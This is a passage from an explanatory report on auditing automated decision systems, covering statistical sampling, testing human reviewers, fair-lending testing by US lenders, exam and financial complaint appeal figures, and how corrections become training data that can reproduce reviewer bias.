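Comparing two groups takes many more cases. Suppose the system is wrong in 2% of decisions about Group A and 4% of decisions about Group B. The usual standard is a test with 5% significance, meaning that it would report a difference 5% of the time if there were none, and 80% power, meaning that it would detect the real difference 80% of the time. The number of cases needed in each group is:

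n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

With only 300 cases in each group, the test would detect this difference about 30% of the time. A company that audits this many cases and reports "no significant difference" has therefore shown very little, because one group could still be suffering twice as many errors.

If Group B makes up 5% of all cases, a simple random sample would have to include about 22,800 cases to contain 1,140 from that group. Drawing a separate random sample from each group requires far fewer cases. The analyst then has to weight the results by each group's share of all cases to get the overall error rate, which here is 2.1% rather than the simple average of 3%.

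The people who check the sample also make mistakes. If the true error rate is 2% and a checker wrongly rejects 3% of the correct decisions, the audit will show an error rate of about 5%. A second person can review the rejected decisions, about 15 in a sample of 300. To avoid anchoring, neither person should see the system's answer before making their own judgment.

In lending, auditors can find cases where the system misread a payslip or applied the wrong rule, but they cannot tell whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because no loan was made. This is known as the selective labels problem.

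### Testing the reviewers

An audit of final decisions doesn't separate the reviewer's mistakes from the system's. A manager can separate them by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewer's ordinary work. Some should show a wrong system answer, to measure how many errors she corrects, and others a correct one, to measure how many she wrongly changes.

An exam board can test its reviewers with essays that several senior examiners have already marked independently. A shop can use old refund requests whose facts it later established. A lender would do better to plant something the loan officer ought to notice, such as a payslip that doesn't match the stated income, than to use old loans with known outcomes. Repayment is a poor measure of whether a single decision was right, because a sensible loan can still default if the borrower falls ill.

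A short test measures a reviewer's performance only roughly. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the errors of a system that is wrong 5% of the time. She reduces errors overall only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 2.1% of the right answers. If she wrongly changes 6 of 200 right answers in a test, her estimated rate is 3%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way, so the manager can't tell whether she is making decisions better or worse. Testing a team of ten reviewers on 200 right answers each narrows the margin to about 0.7 points for the team as a whole, which is enough to judge the team but not each member.

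The test cases should also contain errors at about the same rate as ordinary work, or reviewers will become more suspicious than usual. But if only one case in 50 contains an error, a reviewer has to check 2,500 cases to see 50 errors, so managers have to compromise between a realistic test and a quick one.

Companies often record the override rate instead, because it costs nothing to collect. These invented results show four reviewers who each examined 1,000 decisions, of which 50 were wrong:

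| | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Reviewer 2 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90 |
| Reviewer 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Reviewer 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Reviewers 1 and 2 have the same override rate, but one removes most of the errors and the other almost doubles them. If a manager set a target of 50 overrides, Reviewer 3 could meet it by adding 45 bad ones.

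A change in the override rate is a useful warning. If the rate jumps from 5% to 12% in a week, the cases, the model or the reviewers' instructions have probably changed, and someone should read a sample of the new overrides. A gradual fall could mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. Giving reviewers cases with known answers can show which.

Organisations' reports of their own checking are even weaker evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a British government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The survey doesn't show how many errors these checks caught.

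### How American lenders test for discrimination

Lenders in the United States have tested their models for discrimination for decades, but they rarely say publicly how. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about this testing. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team.

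Staff usually start by sorting models by risk, and those that approve or price loans get the closest examination. They then go through the inputs, removing protected characteristics such as race and looking for proxies, which are inputs so closely related to a protected characteristic that they can stand in for it. Some lenders list inputs as green if they have a clear connection with creditworthiness, yellow if they need more analysis and red if they are forbidden.

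For the riskiest models, lenders also test for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule has worse results for a protected group. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio. If a model approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.8. Lenders often don't know applicants' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses.

One lender considered a model low-risk if its predictions would not widen existing differences in default rates between groups, rather than comparing the groups' approval rates. This method can miss a large gap in approval rates. It also relies on repayment records, which leave out refused applicants.

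If a model fails the test, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative, which predicts about as well but produces a smaller gap. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. This can work for a simple scorecard, but in a complex model the remaining inputs often carry the same information as the one removed. A few lenders instead built thousands of models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the original.

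Many lenders keep demographic data and test results from the people who build a model, to make sure that nobody puts race into it. This often makes bias harder to correct. One engineer said that developers "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong. Another lender gave developers a tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race, but limited how often they could run it because repeated tests could reveal the demographic data indirectly.

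Executives then decide whether to use the alternative. Some developers rejected models that separated good from bad borrowers almost as well as the original, with scores of 0.48 or 0.49 instead of 0.5. Two interviewees thought this was inconsistent, because the same companies tolerate larger losses of accuracy before they retrain a drifting model. Their objection is a good one, because a lender that lets a model's performance fall by 2.5% through drift can't easily claim that a smaller loss is too much to accept for reducing discrimination.

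Lenders did this work mainly because regulators' examiners regularly inspected it. Lenders worried less about lawsuits. Before an inspection, they often wrote a memo explaining why they kept a model despite a disparity, with the test results and their reasons for rejecting any alternatives. Some used the memo to record a serious search for alternatives, and others to defend a decision they had already made. Lenders also tested mostly for disparities by race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

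The interviews are good evidence of how the programmes work, but they don't measure how much discrimination the programmes prevent. Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and the interviewees may have made their own work sound better than it was. The interviews covered models, not underwriters' final decisions.

Federal regulators have since stopped demanding much of this testing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). It also removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Fair housing groups and two companies have challenged the change in court, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that filings will continue until January 2027.

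Lenders still have some reason to keep testing for disparate impact, which according to Mondaq remains illegal under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. But those laws may affect lenders' behaviour less if nobody inspects the testing. Lenders that tested mainly to pass inspections will probably test less.

### Who appeals and how often they succeed

Monitoring by the institution can miss errors that are obvious to the person affected. England's school exams offer unusually complete figures on what happens when people contest a result. Schools and colleges request the reviews, since students cannot apply to the exam boards directly. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) covers GCSEs, which pupils usually take at 16, and AS and A levels, which they take at 17 or 18. Qualifications Wales' *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*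 gives the equivalent figures for Wales:

| Summer 2025 | Grades challenged | Grades changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCSE, England | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| GCSE, Wales | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| AS and A level, England | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| AS and A level, Wales | 2.2% | 0.3% |

In England, about 24% of the challenged grades changed. As with the rescored tests in Dallas, this is not the error rate for all grades. Schools most often challenged a grade 3 at GCSE, one below the grade 4 that many courses and jobs require, and a B at A level.

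Schools' choice of which grades to challenge also helps explain why almost every grade change was upwards. Exam boards raised 58,500 GCSE grades and lowered only 230. When they changed the mark for an individual paper, however, they lowered it about 30% of the time. Schools tend to challenge results just below a grade boundary, where one extra mark can raise the grade but losing one usually leaves it the same.

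The number of challenges is a poor guide to where the errors are. Schools requested reviews for 7.2% of entries for one GCSE English language paper and a similar share for an economics paper, but 17% of the English reviews changed the mark, compared with 76% of the economics reviews. Schools may have challenged English marks as often because pupils need a pass in English more than one in economics.

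Schools in England challenged about three times as large a share of GCSE grades as schools in Wales, and exam boards changed a roughly similar proportion of the challenged grades in both countries. More challenges in Wales might have uncovered more errors, so its lower number of changed grades does not prove that its marking was more accurate.

Financial complaints succeed somewhat more often. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial companies, ruled for the consumer in 30% of complaints in 2025/26, down from 34% the year before (*Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*). These complaints range from fraud to car loans, and many don't involve AI.

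How often complaints succeed depends on who complains and what about. In 2024/25, the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld about 37% of complaints that consumers brought themselves and 27% of those brought by professional representatives. From April to June 2026, the overall rate fell to 26%, but it was 30% excluding complaints about motor finance commission. A change in the rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies are treating customers better or worse.

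Most complaints never reach the ombudsman. Credit Connect's *Financial services complaints rise to 1.87m* (2026) reports that financial companies received 1.87 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and upheld 55.5% of them. They therefore rejected about 830,000 in six months, while the ombudsman received only 214,600 new cases in the whole financial year. Presumably some customers accepted that the company was right and others gave up.

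People sometimes contest decisions that went in their favour. About 8,800 of the 22,800 credit card complaints the ombudsman received in 2025/26 were about irresponsible or unaffordable lending. These customers got the credit they had asked for and later argued that the lender should have refused.

### Errors nobody contests

Schools in England left about 6.2 million grades unchallenged in 2025. If 1% of these were wrong, that would be about 62,000 grades, not far below the 73,000 that exam boards changed after reviews. Nobody knows the real figure, because finding it would require experts to re-mark a random sample of unchallenged work.

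A company that looks only at how many appeals succeed can also misjudge its appeals process. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 1,000 applicants:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 1,000 |
| Refusals reversed | 60 | 200 |
| **Share of appeals that succeed** | **30%** | **20%** |
| **Share of wrongful refusals corrected** | **6%** | **20%** |

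Lender B's success rate is lower because its easier process attracts more weak appeals, but it corrects more than three times as many wrongful refusals. Real lenders don't know the number in the first row. They can estimate part of it by having an officer recheck a random sample of the refusals nobody appealed, looking for misread documents and facts the model didn't use.

### How a correction becomes training data

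Suppose a shop's system refuses to refund a broken parcel because the courier recorded a normal delivery. The customer appeals, and an agent looks at her photograph of the damage and pays the refund. The agent's decision could be used as a label to train the next version of the model.

The shop has to record the system's decision, the agent's decision, her reasons and any new evidence she used. If it stores only "refund granted", the model learns to pay a claim that contradicts the courier's record, but not that the photograph justified the refund. It may then pay similar claims that have no evidence.

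Next, someone has to work out what went wrong. If the company's rules treat the courier's record as final, a manager should change the rule, because retraining the model would not change it. If the system can't process photographs, developers have to add that ability or send such cases to an agent. Retraining is the right remedy only if the system had the evidence and misjudged it.

Before a corrected case goes into the training data, a second agent should decide it independently, and a senior colleague should settle any disagreement, as with essay marks. Developers then retrain the model and test it on a separate random sample of cases, because learning the corrections may have made it worse at other cases.

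Decisions that reviewers leave unchanged need the same caution. When an agent accepts a draft without reading it, the shop's records look as if a person confirmed the answer. If reviewers correct 40% of a system's errors and the shop treats every reviewed case as correct, the other 60% of the errors enter the training data as correct answers.

### How corrections can teach a model bias

If reviewers are biased, a model that learns from their overrides will reproduce their bias. Suppose a model approves 60% of applicants in each of two equally creditworthy groups. Officers accept every approval in Group A but wrongly turn down 10% of those in Group B. The lender trains the next model on these decisions, and it approves 60% of Group A and 54% of Group B. If the officers keep turning down 10% of the approvals in Group B, the third model approves 49% of that group and the fourth approves 44%.

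The officers' override rate for Group B stays at 10% throughout, so a manager watching that rate would see nothing unusual. Repayment records will not reveal the mistake either, because of selective labels.

Independent rechecking slows this down. If a second officer who doesn't know the applicant's group catches 80% of the wrongful refusals before they become labels, Group B's approval rate after three rounds is about 56% instead of 44%. Rechecking doesn't help if the second officer has the same prejudice and can guess the applicant's group from a name or address, so the lender should also compare approval rates before and after each round of retraining and investigate any new gap.

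Corrections are also unrepresentative of all cases. An exam board that trained a model on successful grade appeals in England would be using work that was first marked too low, because almost all of the changed grades went up. The model might learn to mark everyone generously. A lender that trains its model only on referred applications gets no corrections for the errors the model makes with high confidence.

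Adding randomly chosen cases to the training data helps keep the unusual cases found in appeals from dominating it. Suppose an exam board has 2,000 corrected marks from appeals and 1,000 marks from a random sample. It could train the new model on the appeals and 700 of the random marks, giving each random mark more weight than an appeal, and keep the other 300 for testing. To get a random sample for loans, a lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse and accept any resulting losses.

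Retraining only improves future decisions. The customer with the broken parcel has her refund, but the same fault may have affected hundreds of people who did not appeal. Once the shop knows the cause, it can search its records for other claims the system refused because the delivery record looked normal, and ask those customers for a photograph. In Massachusetts, the complaint from teachers in Lowell led to new scores for pupils in 145 districts, most of whom presumably never questioned their marks.
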